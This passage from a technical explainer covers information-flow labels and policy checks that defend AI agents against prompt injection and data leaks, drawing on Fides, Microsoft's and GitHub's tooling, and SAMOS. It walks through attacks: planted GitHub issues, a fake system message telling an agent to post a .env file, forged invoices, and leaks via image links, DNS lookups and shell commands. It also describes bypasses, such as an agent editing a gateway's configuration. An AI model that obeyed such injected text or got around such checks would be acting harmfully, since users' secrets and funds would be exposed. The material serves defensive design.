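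For tools that send data, a developer can require both rules or accept either one. Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel accepts either. It allows the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read it. If some may not, it asks the user. Under this policy, the agent could post Priya's figures in a channel that includes Marco, provided it had read only colleagues' messages. But according to the same article, the agent must not email such a reply to Marco on its own. Preventing that email requires applying the confidentiality rule even when the context is trusted.

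Costa and colleagues chose which rules each tool in their tests had to satisfy. Emails and chat messages had to satisfy at least one of the two rules. Payments, bookings and deletions had to satisfy the integrity rule. Only one tool, which adds participants to an existing calendar event, had to satisfy both.

Neither rule protects the user from a false answer. In the attack that hid a contract deadline, the consequential-action rule could stop the agent from marking the message as read, but the agent could still leave the deadline out of its summary. This is because Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential.

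An experiment by Zverev and colleagues gives some idea of how much protection a system loses when it lacks one of the two rules. They built 28 linked websites with a correct label on every page element, and prepared 56 attacks. Whenever a model's input contained untrusted text, they let the attacker dictate the model's output, so the results didn't depend on the model's own resistance to injection. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, which enforces both rules. UCM, the method from *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), keeps untrusted text away from the agent but doesn't track confidential data, and between 4.6 and 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded against it. SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data crosses from one website to another, let through 53.2 to 73.2 percent. It doesn't stop an attack that makes the agent post private account details in a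 public comment on the same site.

SPIDES completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of 56 harmless tasks, depending on the model. It also hides text from the agent, so that result doesn't come from the two rules alone. The test websites came with labels, but owners of real websites would have to add them.

### Four labels and five tools

The table below shows how the rules apply to a simple agent in which each call takes the label of the context. Posts and messages must satisfy both rules. "Block" can also mean that the software asks the user first.

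| Tool | Trusted, public | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a private file | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Search the web | allow | block | allow | block |
| Post publicly | allow | block | block | block |
| Message a named colleague | allow | allow if the colleague may read everything in the context | block | block |
| Pay | allow | allow | block | block |

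Reading a private file on the company's own system sends nothing out and changes nothing, so neither rule restricts it, whatever the context's label. But reading the file makes the context secret, and the agent can then no longer take the actions forbidden under that label.

A web search changes nothing, but it sends the query to an outside company. Microsoft suggests allowing a read-only tool that reaches the open internet only when all its arguments are public, which rules out searches from secret contexts, whether trusted or untrusted. An attacker may well influence a search from an untrusted, public context, but that context contains no secrets to leak. The search results make the context untrusted, so an agent that has to both search and make a payment must pay first, even though that order is seldom useful.

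The agent may post publicly only from a trusted, public context. A post from either secret context would violate the confidentiality rule. A post from an untrusted, public context would leak nothing, but a stranger could decide what appears under Alex's name. Blocking that last case prevents a coding agent from replying publicly to strangers' bug reports. Microsoft's milder rule for GitHub forbids public posts only from an untrusted, private context, so it allows these replies.

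A message to a colleague is less risky because its readers are known. An agent with a trusted, secret context may send it if the colleague is in the set of permitted readers. Both untrusted contexts fail the consequential-action rule, but a developer who requires only one of the two rules to be met would still allow the message if the colleague may read everything in the context. Costa and colleagues do this in their tests, but they block messages that contain an untrusted link, since opening the link could send data to an attacker.

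In the table, whether a payment is allowed depends only on integrity. The payee sees the amount and the reference text, so a payment sends some data. But if the confidentiality rule applied in full, the agent couldn't pay an outside supplier after checking Alex's bank balance. Costa and colleagues also check only integrity for payments. Small amounts of secret data can still leak through the reference text, but an attacker can't direct the leak through the agent's context.

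Rules of this kind make an agent less useful when they apply to the whole context. Costa and colleagues ran a basic agent on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with and without their checks.

| Setting | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

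The task completion rate fell from about 82 to 41 percent, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. It did not fall in the travel setting because many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks, and none leaked. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The file is untrusted, so the agent can no longer make the payment.

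In return, successful attacks fell from 152 to zero. Costa and colleagues reached zero after inspecting the cases that AgentDojo still counted as successes. Some were Slack messages that an attacker had induced but the policy allowed, because they contained no link and leaked nothing. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, although attackers could still influence some of what the agent did.

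### Refusing to read

The GitHub attack needed a context that contained both untrusted and confidential text. A third restriction prevents this combination. The software refuses to open confidential stores once untrusted text is in the context, and refuses to open untrusted pages once confidential text is in the context.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) includes half of this restriction in an example policy for a research assistant. If the most recent input is untrusted, the assistant may not read confidential resources unless the user confirms. Taken literally, this policy would let a later trusted message lift the ban while the untrusted text is still in the context. Checking the context label avoids this problem.

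A company can also rule out the combination before the agent starts. In an example from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that can read the company database can't send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the software removes the permission to communicate. This has the same drawback as Meta's Rule of Two, because it depends on what the agent could read.

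Restricting reads stops some harmless tasks. Suppose Alex asks for a comparison of a confidential budget with a supplier's public price list that only Alex will see. The agent has to read both documents but sends nothing, so a check on sending would let it finish. An agent that planned perfectly could complete at least as many tasks under a check on sending alone as under the same check plus a restriction on reading, because it could always choose not to open a document.

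Agents sometimes read untrusted data they don't need. In one AgentDojo task, the user named a Slack channel, but the agent fetched the list of all channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so reading it lowered the integrity of the agent's context, and the agent failed the task. Further reading can't restore that integrity, but if the read is refused, the agent can still choose another route.

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, replaces the refusal with a warning. Before a read, it computes the label the context would have afterward. If that label is stricter, the agent must either explicitly accept the restriction or read in a separate branch. This keeps the budget comparison possible and gives the agent a chance to reconsider a careless read. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* mentions a more permissive design, an "untrusted mode" in which the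 agent can see a stranger's text but can't then, for example, navigate away from the page.

Restricting what an agent can read also protects better against developer mistakes, such as failing to notice that a tool can send data out. If the system checks only sending, the agent's context may contain both a secret and an attacker's instructions, and the attacker needs only to find the overlooked tool. A restriction on reading makes that tool much less useful to an attacker, because the secret and the instructions are never in the context together.

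But a restriction on reading doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes. Priya's and Marco's emails are both trusted, so the agent may read both, and only a check on sending can stop the reply. The software also has to determine the label before the read, which isn't always possible. For example, it can't predict whether a GitHub search will return something from a private repository. Restrictions on reading therefore work better alongside the confidentiality rule than as a replacement for it.

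Some tools read data and send it in a single call. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. Before the call, the context contains nothing confidential, so a check on the current label passes, and the label changes only after the ledger has been sent. The policy should check L ⊔ d, where L is the current context label and d is the label that the tool declares for the data it will read. APPA checks the actual result again before adding it to the context, because a tool may return more than it declared.

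### Rules on single arguments

So far, every part of a call has had the same label as the context. If the software inserts a stored result into a call as an argument without showing it to the model, as Fides can, the result keeps its own label. A policy can then set a different condition for each argument.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a tool, `send_message(recipient, message)`. The policy requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allows an untrusted message. Suppose Alex asks the agent to send the three latest emails to Priya on Slack. A stranger may have written one of them, but did not influence the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. If the rule applied to the whole context instead, the task would fail as soon as the emails entered it.

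Argument rules help with confidentiality in the same way. Microsoft's Teams policy checks only the confidentiality of the message text, so a secret the agent has read elsewhere doesn't restrict a message whose text never passed through the model.

It is hard to decide which tool arguments should be allowed to contain untrusted data. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues checked the integrity of the decision to call a tool but not the integrity of its arguments. This is reasonable for the body of a Slack message. For a payment, it would let an agent make a trusted decision to pay a bill and then send the money to an account number supplied by a stranger. Rules about arguments also don't help once the model has read everything.

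### Four hard cases

Suppose Alex's agent has read a confidential memo about a company that Alex's employer wants to buy, and then tries to search the web for that company's latest financial results. The query contains only the name of a well-known company, but it would tell the search provider who is interested. The confidentiality rule rightly blocks this query, but it also blocks a harmless search for train times from the same context. If the employer has a suitable contract with the search provider, it could count the provider as a permitted reader of the memo. The agent could then make both queries, but it still couldn't visit the websites in the results, because their owners aren't permitted readers.

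Links are harder because they can hide a channel. If the agent's answer contains an image, displaying it to Alex automatically sends the image's web address, including any secret in it, to the server that hosts the image. R therefore has to include whoever runs that server as well as Alex. Microsoft treats links to hosts that are not on an approved list as public channels, so an answer from a secret context can't contain one. This check has to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls. Costa and colleagues don't check answers by default, but note that a developer can move the check earlier in the loop so that it covers answers too.

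A summary of secret data that only its owner will see is safe by comparison. If every tool runs with Alex's permissions, Alex may read every source and so belongs to the intersection of their readers. The set R is just {Alex}, and the rule allows the summary as long as it contains no active links. This argument doesn't hold for an agent that runs under a shared service account, because the account may have access to files that Alex can't read. The summary may still be wrong if the context includes a stranger's text.

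The most awkward case is a payment whose account number comes from an invoice, because the label records where the number came from but not whether it belongs to the supplier. A rule on the whole context blocks any payment after the agent reads the invoice. An argument rule that requires a trusted recipient also blocks the payment, even if the invoice never entered the context. If the policy ignores the argument's label, the agent pays whatever account the invoice lists, even if the invoice is forged.

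### Rules on destinations

A policy can also start from the user's request and limit where data or money may go, without labeling any content. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) does this with rules written for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts facts from the request, such as recipients and account numbers, into a small table. A model then writes rules that refer to this table, and ordinary code applies them to every tool call. For example, the agent may email only the address given in the request, and if the request doesn't name a recipient, the rules forbid all email. A stranger's text can't change these rules because the model writes them before the agent has read any.

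For the request "Please buy a smart watch for me", the model wrote six rules. Five forbade the agent to visit web pages, submit web forms, send emails, transfer money or change the account password. The sixth allowed it to add a product to the shopping cart only if the product's number appeared in search results about smart watches.

Searches themselves have no restrictions. The instructions for writing rules forbid any limit on search terms, on the grounds that limits would give no security benefit and would disrupt legitimate work. This makes sense for a shop's own catalogue, but a search on the open web can reveal a secret, as the query about the takeover target does. The instructions also leave web visits unrestricted when the request names no site, and rely on other checks to catch bad addresses. (The rules for the smart watch were stricter than the instructions required.)

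Summers and colleagues tested the system on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, using the open-weight model Qwen3 235B. The agent completed 61 percent of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. With each of the other nine defenses they tested, the agent completed far fewer tasks or many attacks succeeded.

Much of the benefit came from explaining each refusal to the agent. When the agent received the reason and a suggestion for what to do instead, it completed 6.5 percentage points more tasks than with no defense. With only a generic message about a violation, it completed 10.5 points fewer, and when the first violation ended the run, 36.2 points fewer. Attack success was close to zero in every version. Label checks could give similar explanations, since an agent that knows why a call failed is more likely to find a permitted alternative.

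A destination rule checks whether the recipient is authorized, not whether that recipient may see the content. If Alex asks the agent to answer Marco, Marco is an authorized recipient, and the rule lets the agent send him Priya's figures. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the same weakness in a coding agent that was allowed to upload status reports to an approved service. Following an injected instruction, the agent added a secret to the upload, and the secret went through. The paper concludes that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". In their instructions, Summers and colleagues call a list of permitted destinations "sufficient" when the user has named the destination. That holds against an outside attacker who can't read the approved channel, but not against the agent's own mistakes, which a label check on the content would catch.

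Sometimes the user can't name the destination. If Alex asks the agent to pay a bill on a supplier's website, for example, the account number has to come from the page. Summers and colleagues then require the number to appear in a page the agent fetched. This stops the agent from inventing a number or taking one from an unrelated email, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can add their own account number to the bill. A language model therefore also examines the page and rejects the payment if a prompt injection seems to have planted the number.

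The guarantee then depends on a model's judgement of text that an attacker may have written. AgentDyn puts necessary information and injected instructions in the same document, so the result of zero successful attacks on it depends partly on this judge. Summers and colleagues used only one stock style of attack in that test, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attacks designed against the judge would do better. A forged bill might contain a different account number but no instructions, which would give the judge little to detect.

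*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), notes that a source may help the agent identify a recipient the user has already permitted without having the authority to add a new one. In its example, a trusted directory supplies the address of Alice, the partner contact the user meant, while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. The agent may use the address from the directory, but the document can't authorize a message to Bob. Under the same rule, the agent could use an invoice to select a supplier from a list Alex has approved, and the software would take the account number from that list. The agent could then pay known suppliers automatically, but it would have to ask Alex before paying a new one or using a changed account number.

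## Where the check is enforced: agent software, tool servers and the network

A label policy can't stop data from leaving by a route the policy engine doesn't cover. Developers can place the check in the agent's own software, in a gateway that relays calls to outside tools, in an operating-system sandbox around the agent's processes, or in a proxy that relays its network traffic. The information available to the check depends on where it runs.

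| Place of the check | Information available there | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | the context label, the requested tool and its arguments | anything a program does after a tool call has started it |
| Tool gateway | the calls and results it relays, with any labels attached to them | built-in tools and direct network connections |
| Operating-system sandbox | every file and connection that the agent's processes try to open | misuse of a permitted file or connection |
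| Network proxy | the destination, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it | secrets sent to a permitted destination |

In the GitHub attack, the agent's software had received both the planted issue and the private files, so it could have kept a context label and refused the pull request. A gateway would have relayed the same calls and results, so it could have computed much the same label. But a sandbox or a proxy would have detected only another connection to GitHub, and the agent needed access to GitHub to read the issues. Encryption normally hides everything except the host name from a proxy, so the proxy can't distinguish a pull request on a public repository from one on a private repository.

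The agent's software is therefore the natural place for a label check, but a check there is also the easiest to bypass if the agent can run programs.

### Why the shell is the hard case

An email tool only sends email, and a policy can check its recipients and text because they are separate arguments. Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer. One shell command can read a private file, compress it and upload it to a stranger's server. The file never enters the model's context, so the context label is still "public" when the upload happens.

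Inspecting a command's text doesn't help much. NVIDIA's red team gives two examples in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. Coding agents routinely run `pytest`, which executes a project's tests, and `npm install`, which downloads packages and may run their code. An attacker who can influence the tests or the choice of package can use these commands to run any code, but the commands look harmless, and a second model that reviews them tends to accept them.

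A check in the agent's software runs before a command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the software loses visibility and control once the command launches a process of its own. It therefore recommends operating-system controls, such as Seatbelt on macOS, which apply to every process in the sandbox no matter what started it. These controls block the forbidden connection itself, so they work even if the command wasn't recognized as malicious.

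NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block an agent from contacting arbitrary sites, writing files outside its workspace, and changing configuration files anywhere. The restriction on configuration files also protects label checks at a gateway, which receives the agent's tool calls only because a configuration file directs them there. If the agent can edit that file, it can bypass the gateway and connect to a tool server directly.

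A shell command run in the sandbox still needs a label. Under the rule for tools that read and send in one call, the policy must check the join of the context label and the labels of all files the command may read. If the sandbox contains private code, every command with network access counts as sending private code.

A developer can avoid this by removing the shell's network access. Commands can still read and compute, and their output enters the context with the joined label. To send anything, the agent has to call a separate tool, whose calls can be checked against the policy. But `npm install` no longer works unless the packages are already on the machine or the sandbox makes an exception for the server that supplies them.

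### Fixed and label-dependent egress

Such exceptions are usually set out in an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact. NVIDIA advises denying all outgoing connections by default and allowing only the minimum that the agent's tasks require. It says the controls should cover every network boundary and that the agent should be unable to change them. In its sandboxing guidance, NVIDIA also recommends that only designated servers resolve domain names. Otherwise a program can leak a secret by looking up a name that contains it, even if it never connects to the site.

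The red team based this advice on six months of attacks on agents, many of them connected to a company's chat system. Where the network was open, the team could make an agent start a "reverse shell", a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the agent's machine. Under strict network limits, the team had to do everything through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable.

The limits did not stop every leak. The team gradually persuaded several agents to reveal passwords or access tokens in the chat, which was a permitted channel. NVIDIA's remedy is to keep such credentials out of the agent's environment. A label check on the agent's answers could also have stopped these leaks if the software had put a restrictive label on the command output containing the credentials. A permitted service can also forward traffic to destinations that aren't on the list, as in the July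 2026 incident described in GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026).

A fixed allowlist permits the same destinations throughout a session. Suppose Alex's agent may contact only the company's code server and a public package registry. The agent can't read documentation elsewhere on the web, even when it has no secret to leak. It can also still contact the registry after reading Priya's figures, although the registry's operator isn't permitted to read them. If the list depended on the context label, the agent could start with access to the whole web and be limited to the company's server once it had read the figures. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog suggests a similar rule for tools, under which a session that has accessed private data can no longer use tools that reach outside parties.

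If the list of allowed destinations depends on the label, the agent's software and the proxy have to coordinate, because the software keeps the label and the proxy controls the connections. The software has to signal the proxy to narrow the list before private data becomes available. The proxy must then close any open connections that the new list doesn't allow, since a program started earlier in the session may still be running.

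Most of the advantage over a fixed allowlist disappears when the agent has a shell. The label must then cover every file the shell can read, and a coding agent can usually read private code from the start, so its allowlist would start narrow and stay narrow. A developer can recover some of the benefit by keeping private files out of the sandbox until the agent needs them.

### Microsoft's and GitHub's implementation

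Microsoft and GitHub put the label check in the agent's software and use MCP to carry the labels. MCP messages have a metadata field, `_meta`, for information that the protocol doesn't define. A tool server can put a label in this field when it returns a result, and the agent's software can do the same when it calls a tool. Each label comes with a path to the part of the message it covers and passes upward to any enclosing part without its own label. Programs that don't support labels ignore the field and work as before.

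A server can use the same field to publish a policy for each of its tools. Microsoft's prototype uses Rego, an existing language for access rules, and each policy returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". A policy can use other tools to get facts that aren't in the tool call, provided those tools are read-only and don't reach the open internet. The Teams policy from the previous section looks up a channel's members this way.

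GitHub's MCP server attaches labels if the client enables them in its configuration. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), its code had labeling rules for four kinds of result in May 2026, including file contents and lists of issues. Version 1.3.0 raised the number to 17. The server doesn't block anything itself and leaves enforcement to separate software.

Labels can be missing even for a supported kind of result. A GitHub code change that added labels for individual issues describes them as "best-effort". If the server can't find out whether a repository is public, it returns the issue without a label. The client then has to assume one, and a client that assumes "public" could let text from a private repository leak.

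Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them. Setting up each tool requires describing the structure of its results, writing a short Python function that computes their labels, and choosing or writing a policy. Microsoft did this for selected tools in its own mail and Teams servers.

In Copilot CLI, the experimental flag `FIDES_IFC` turns on the tracking loop described earlier and makes the program check the context label before certain calls to GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft acknowledges that the checks don't yet cover all tools, or any other MCP servers. If the agent opened a pull request with a shell command instead of the server's tool, the tool's policy wouldn't apply. A hook listed in the release notes *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.51-3* lets developers control the metadata on outgoing MCP requests, so they could attach their own labels.

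### Checks in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft also added label checks to its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. The checks run as middleware, code that the framework calls before and after every tool call. After a call, the middleware reads the labels on the result and updates the context label. Before the next call, it compares the context label with the limits the developer set for that tool. The developer can forbid a tool from running in an untrusted context and can set a maximum confidentiality level for the context it runs in.

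Microsoft's documentation gives an example of an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. The agent can read issues and files, write files and post public comments. An attacker files a plausible bug report that ends with a fake system message. The message is an instruction to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post its contents as a comment.

1. The agent reads the issue, which has the label "untrusted, public". The context becomes untrusted.
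2. The model is fooled and requests the file. The middleware allows this, because reading the file sends nothing out. The file's label is "trusted, private", so the context is now untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post the comment. The posting tool has a cap of "public", so the middleware blocks the call or asks the user, depending on the settings.

If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file, the middleware would have refused the write after step 1, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept an untrusted context. By default, the framework also keeps the text of the issue out of the main model's context. The agent can then question a separate model that reads the text but has no tools. It can also ask to read the text directly, but this makes the context untrusted, and the framework logs the request.

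The framework's default for results is less cautious, treating them as untrusted and public unless the developer labels them. Microsoft describes this as secure by default, which is true for integrity, but it is the most permissive choice for confidentiality. If the developer in the example forgot to label the file-reading tool's results, the contents of `.env` would count as public, and the cap on the posting tool would not stop the comment.

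The framework also has only three levels of confidentiality (public, private, and a highest level for credentials and personal data) and no lists of readers. Either the email tool accepts private data, and the agent can send Priya's figures to Marco, or it doesn't, and the agent can't answer any email after reading private mail. The policies in Microsoft's gateway prototype do use lists of readers.

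Microsoft marks the feature as experimental, and only the Python version of the framework has it so far. A dry-run mode tracks labels without blocking calls, so developers can see what the feature would have blocked.

### Defaults from tool annotations

Tool annotations have a more cautious default. MCP lets a server describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints, and the protocol specifies what to assume when a hint is missing.

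| Hint | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | no |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool's changes may destroy something | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | no |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside parties | yes |

Microsoft suggests policies based on these hints. A read-only tool can always run if it stays within a closed system. If it reaches the open internet, the rule for web searches from the previous section applies. A destructive tool may need the user's approval for every call. A tool without hints counts as destructive, so it would need the same approval. According to the protocol's blog, many servers ship without hints, and agent programs vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

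These suggestions don't cover tools that add something without destroying anything, such as a tool that opens a public pull request, which is how the data got out in the GitHub attack. A policy based on hints therefore needs another rule, for instance that a tool that writes to outside parties must satisfy the confidentiality rule.

The hints are also only as reliable as the server that supplies them. A malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. The specification therefore tells agent programs not to rely on hints from untrusted servers, but according to the Model Context Protocol blog, most programs trust any server that has been installed. The blog recommends using hints as one input to a policy engine, and using network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

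GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted an extension to the Model Context Protocol that would describe tool results as well as tools. A summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862* lists markers for private and sensitive results, and rules for keeping those markers as data moves through a session. A search result could have a separate marker for each item. The protocol's index of proposals still lists the extension as a draft.

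### SAMOS

A gateway can also enforce the whole check using only labels on tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis from Brown University, presents SAMOS, a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. Each label is either "high" or "low". Optional annotations list the files, network addresses and programs the tool needs, and an administrator can use them to restrict the container the tool runs in.

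SAMOS keeps one confidentiality level for each session and updates it after every tool call. In the GitHub attack, the agent first lists the issues in a public repository, and the session's level becomes "low". When the planted issue makes the agent request a file from a private repository, the gateway blocks the request because private data would enter a session that has read public data. Because the gateway blocks the read, the agent never gets the secret.

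Per-tool labels are easy to assign, but they don't distinguish between the pieces of data a tool returns. GitHub's `get_file_contents` tool reads files from both public and private repositories, and no single label suits both. Ntousakis proposes either splitting it into two tools or having the tool report the repository's status with each result. GitHub's server now does something close to the second. With that option, the gateway receives the label only after the tool has read the file, but it could still withhold the result from the agent.

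SAMOS also has no integrity label. It treats everything public as a possible source of attacks, so an agent that has read a project's public documentation can't then open a private file, even if it sends nothing. Data from a private source doesn't trigger this restriction, even if an employee has pasted a stranger's text into it. Instructions planted in that text could still make the agent delete something, because SAMOS can't apply the consequential-action rule.

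Ntousakis acknowledges that two levels may be too few for complex uses and that labeling tools by hand may not scale. The thesis tests SAMOS only on the GitHub attack and doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the gateway would block.

SAMOS uses MCP sessions to identify which calls belong together, but the protocol dropped sessions in July 2026 and now handles each request independently (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that records what a session has read would need another way to identify the session, such as an identifier that the agent's software sends with every call. Microsoft's design is less affected because the agent's software keeps the context label and attaches it to each request.

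### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on routine repository jobs such as sorting issues, combines several of these checks. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent with a shell could search the machine for credentials, then upload them or hide them in a public comment. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container behind a firewall. The agent reaches its tools through a gateway in a second container and the language model through a separate proxy.

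The gateway labels each item from GitHub with one of the five levels of trust described earlier and removes items below a minimum before the model receives the result. This resembles the strict version of Biba's rules. The context never becomes less trusted than the minimum, so the agent doesn't lose permissions as it works. But an agent with the minimum set to "approved" can't read bug reports from strangers, even though reading them may be its purpose. Maintainers can lower the minimum for such jobs or approve individual items.

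According to GitHub's documentation, the minimum level is "approved" by default in public repositories, and private repositories have no filter unless someone sets one. Before the agent starts, a workflow may fetch data from GitHub with command-line calls. These calls don't go through the gateway, so a separate proxy filters them. The proxy applies the minimum level but not the list of blocked users, because the system reads that list only after the proxy has started. A blocked user's text could therefore reach a setup step if it otherwise meets the minimum.

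GitHub has changed its approach to private data several times. It first used an automatic lockdown, a fixed rule that kept workflows in public repositories from using private ones. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that the integrity filter replaced the lockdown in March. The filter controls what the agent reads but not where private data goes. GitHub Next wrote that the system tracked secrecy labels but did not yet enforce them, so it could not prevent leaks between repositories.

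The gateway software also lets an administrator list the secrecy labels that an output channel accepts. For a workflow that may read only one private repository, the channel accepts that repository's label. But if the workflow may read all repositories, the standard setting in GitHub's documentation is to accept everything, so the list offers no protection where a leak between repositories is most likely.

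SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported in July 2026 that security researchers had used a single planted issue to extract private data from a GitHub AI workflow. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured.

By July 12, the gateway had two default protections against flows from private to public repositories. One restricts the agent to public repositories, and the other checks the visibility of the place that receives the output. On that date, GitHub merged a code change that lets a workflow's author turn both off, although the product's strict mode rejects this. An author can also exempt particular servers from the second protection.

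### Labels and fixed limits in current products

Most of the restrictions in GitHub's and Microsoft's products do not depend on what the agent has read so far.

| Product or feature | Basis of the decision | Changes with what the agent has read? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot sandbox policies | an administrator's rules for files and network access | no |
| Copilot content exclusions | a list of files that the agent may not use | no |
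| Secret scanning in GitHub's MCP server | the text of the tool call | no |
| Integrity filter in Agentic Workflows | the label of each item and a fixed minimum | no |
| Copilot CLI with the experimental flag | the context label | yes |
| Agent Framework with label checks | the context label | yes |

Both features that use the context label are experimental. The integrity filter uses labels, but its minimum stays the same throughout a run.

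In September 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of sandbox policies, which let companies control which files and network addresses Copilot can access in JetBrains programming tools. Users can't override these restrictions. In the same month, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that Copilot's app and terminal program now leave out files that an administrator has excluded. An excluded file can't leak through the model's context, but the agent can't use it for the task either, even when the agent has no way to send anything out.

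Secret scanning examines the data itself for credentials such as access tokens. GitHub (2025) introduced it for tool calls that involve public repositories, and warns that it won't stop leaks of other data. In the attack on the Pacman repository, the pull request revealed a salary and a plan to move abroad. Neither is a credential, so the scanner would have let the request through. A context label would have blocked it without having to recognize which text was private.

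## Keeping sensitive or untrusted text out of the context

A document affects the context label only if the model reads it, and an agent can do many tasks without reading the documents involved. To forward a report, for example, it needs only the report's location and the recipient. The main remedy for label creep is to store data outside the context and let the model refer to it by name, so the context label doesn't change.

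### Passing data by name

Costa and colleagues describe a planner that keeps a memory alongside the conversation history. When a tool returns a result, the planner stores the result and its label in a new variable and adds only the variable's name to the history. The model can then use the name as an argument in a later tool call. Just before the call runs, the planner replaces the name with the stored text, so the text reaches the tool without ever entering the model's context.

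Suppose again that the user wants their three latest emails sent to a colleague on Slack. The model requests two calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)`
2. `send_message(to=colleague, message=#read_emails_0#)`

A basic agent makes the same two calls, but the first call puts the emails in its context, so a rule on the whole context blocks the second. If the emails are kept in a variable instead, the context stays trusted. Any instructions in the emails to write to someone else will reach the colleague as part of the forwarded text, but the planner will never read them.

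The model may mistype a variable's name or invent one. With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks any next token that would break a required format, so it can limit the model to names that exist.

### A second model that reads but has no tools

Some tasks, such as summarizing emails, require a model to read untrusted text. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting such tasks between two models, which is known as the dual-model or dual LLM pattern. The planner has the tools but doesn't read untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An attacker who takes control of the quarantined model can therefore only make it write a bad answer. The same underlying model can be used for both, as long as the calls are separate.

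In Fides, the planner reaches the quarantined model through a tool called `query_llm`. If the user wants the colleague to get a summary instead of the emails themselves, the planner makes three calls:

1. It fetches the three latest emails, which go into the variable `#read_emails_0#`.
2. It asks the quarantined model to summarize that variable.
3. It sends the colleague the answer, again by naming a variable.

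The quarantined model receives only the planner's question and the emails. Fides stores the answer in a new variable and labels it with the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables in the query. The planner shouldn't read this answer either, because an attacker could use an email to make the quarantined model copy malicious instructions into it.

An attacker can still spoil the summary. In an example from Costa et al., one of the emails contains instructions to produce an empty summary. The colleague then gets an empty message, but the attacker can't change who receives it or make the agent do anything else. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside mail.

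The same labels protect secrets. Suppose Alex asks the agent to answer Marco's latest email, and the agent has stored both that email and Priya's sales preview in variables. If the planner gives the quarantined model only Marco's email, the reply is labeled {Alex, Marco}, and the agent may send it. If the planner also includes Priya's preview, the reply is labeled {Alex}, and the confidentiality rule blocks it.

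Microsoft's Agent Framework hides untrusted results from the main model by default, and developers can choose a cheaper quarantined model to process them. When a long document is hidden, the main model doesn't have to process it, but the agent needs a second model call to get any information from it. The quarantined model answers one question per call and can't hold a longer exchange. Developers can turn hiding off and rely on the label checks alone, which Microsoft says is simpler to debug.

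### Hiding only the fields that would raise the label

Storing every result whole in a variable would leave the planner with little to plan with, so Fides hides data only if its label is more restrictive than the current context label. It first checks the label of the whole result. If adding the result would make the context label more restrictive, Fides stores the whole result in a variable. Otherwise, it applies the same test to each field or list item. Adding the data that remains visible does not change the context label.

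For an email with a trusted date and an untrusted body, the planner sees the date and a variable name in place of the body. This partial view can be enough for tasks that seem to require reading the hidden text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Fides hides the channel names and messages because they are untrusted, but the planner can still see how many messages each list contains. One channel's list is empty, so the planner adds Alice to `#get_channels-result-0-3#` without learning the channel's name.

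Strictly speaking, the number of messages is untrusted too, since anyone who can post in a channel can change it. A stranger could influence where Alice ends up without affecting the context label, because what gets hidden depends on labels, which can be wrong.

Whether Fides hides text also depends on what the agent has read so far. If the context is already untrusted, another untrusted email can't lower its integrity any further, so the planner sees the email in full. Kolluri and colleagues use this in Prudentia, an agent built on Fides. Once Prudentia has opened one untrusted variable, the context is no longer trusted, so it opens all the others, because keeping them hidden would no longer preserve any permissions.

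### Tasks that depend on what the data say

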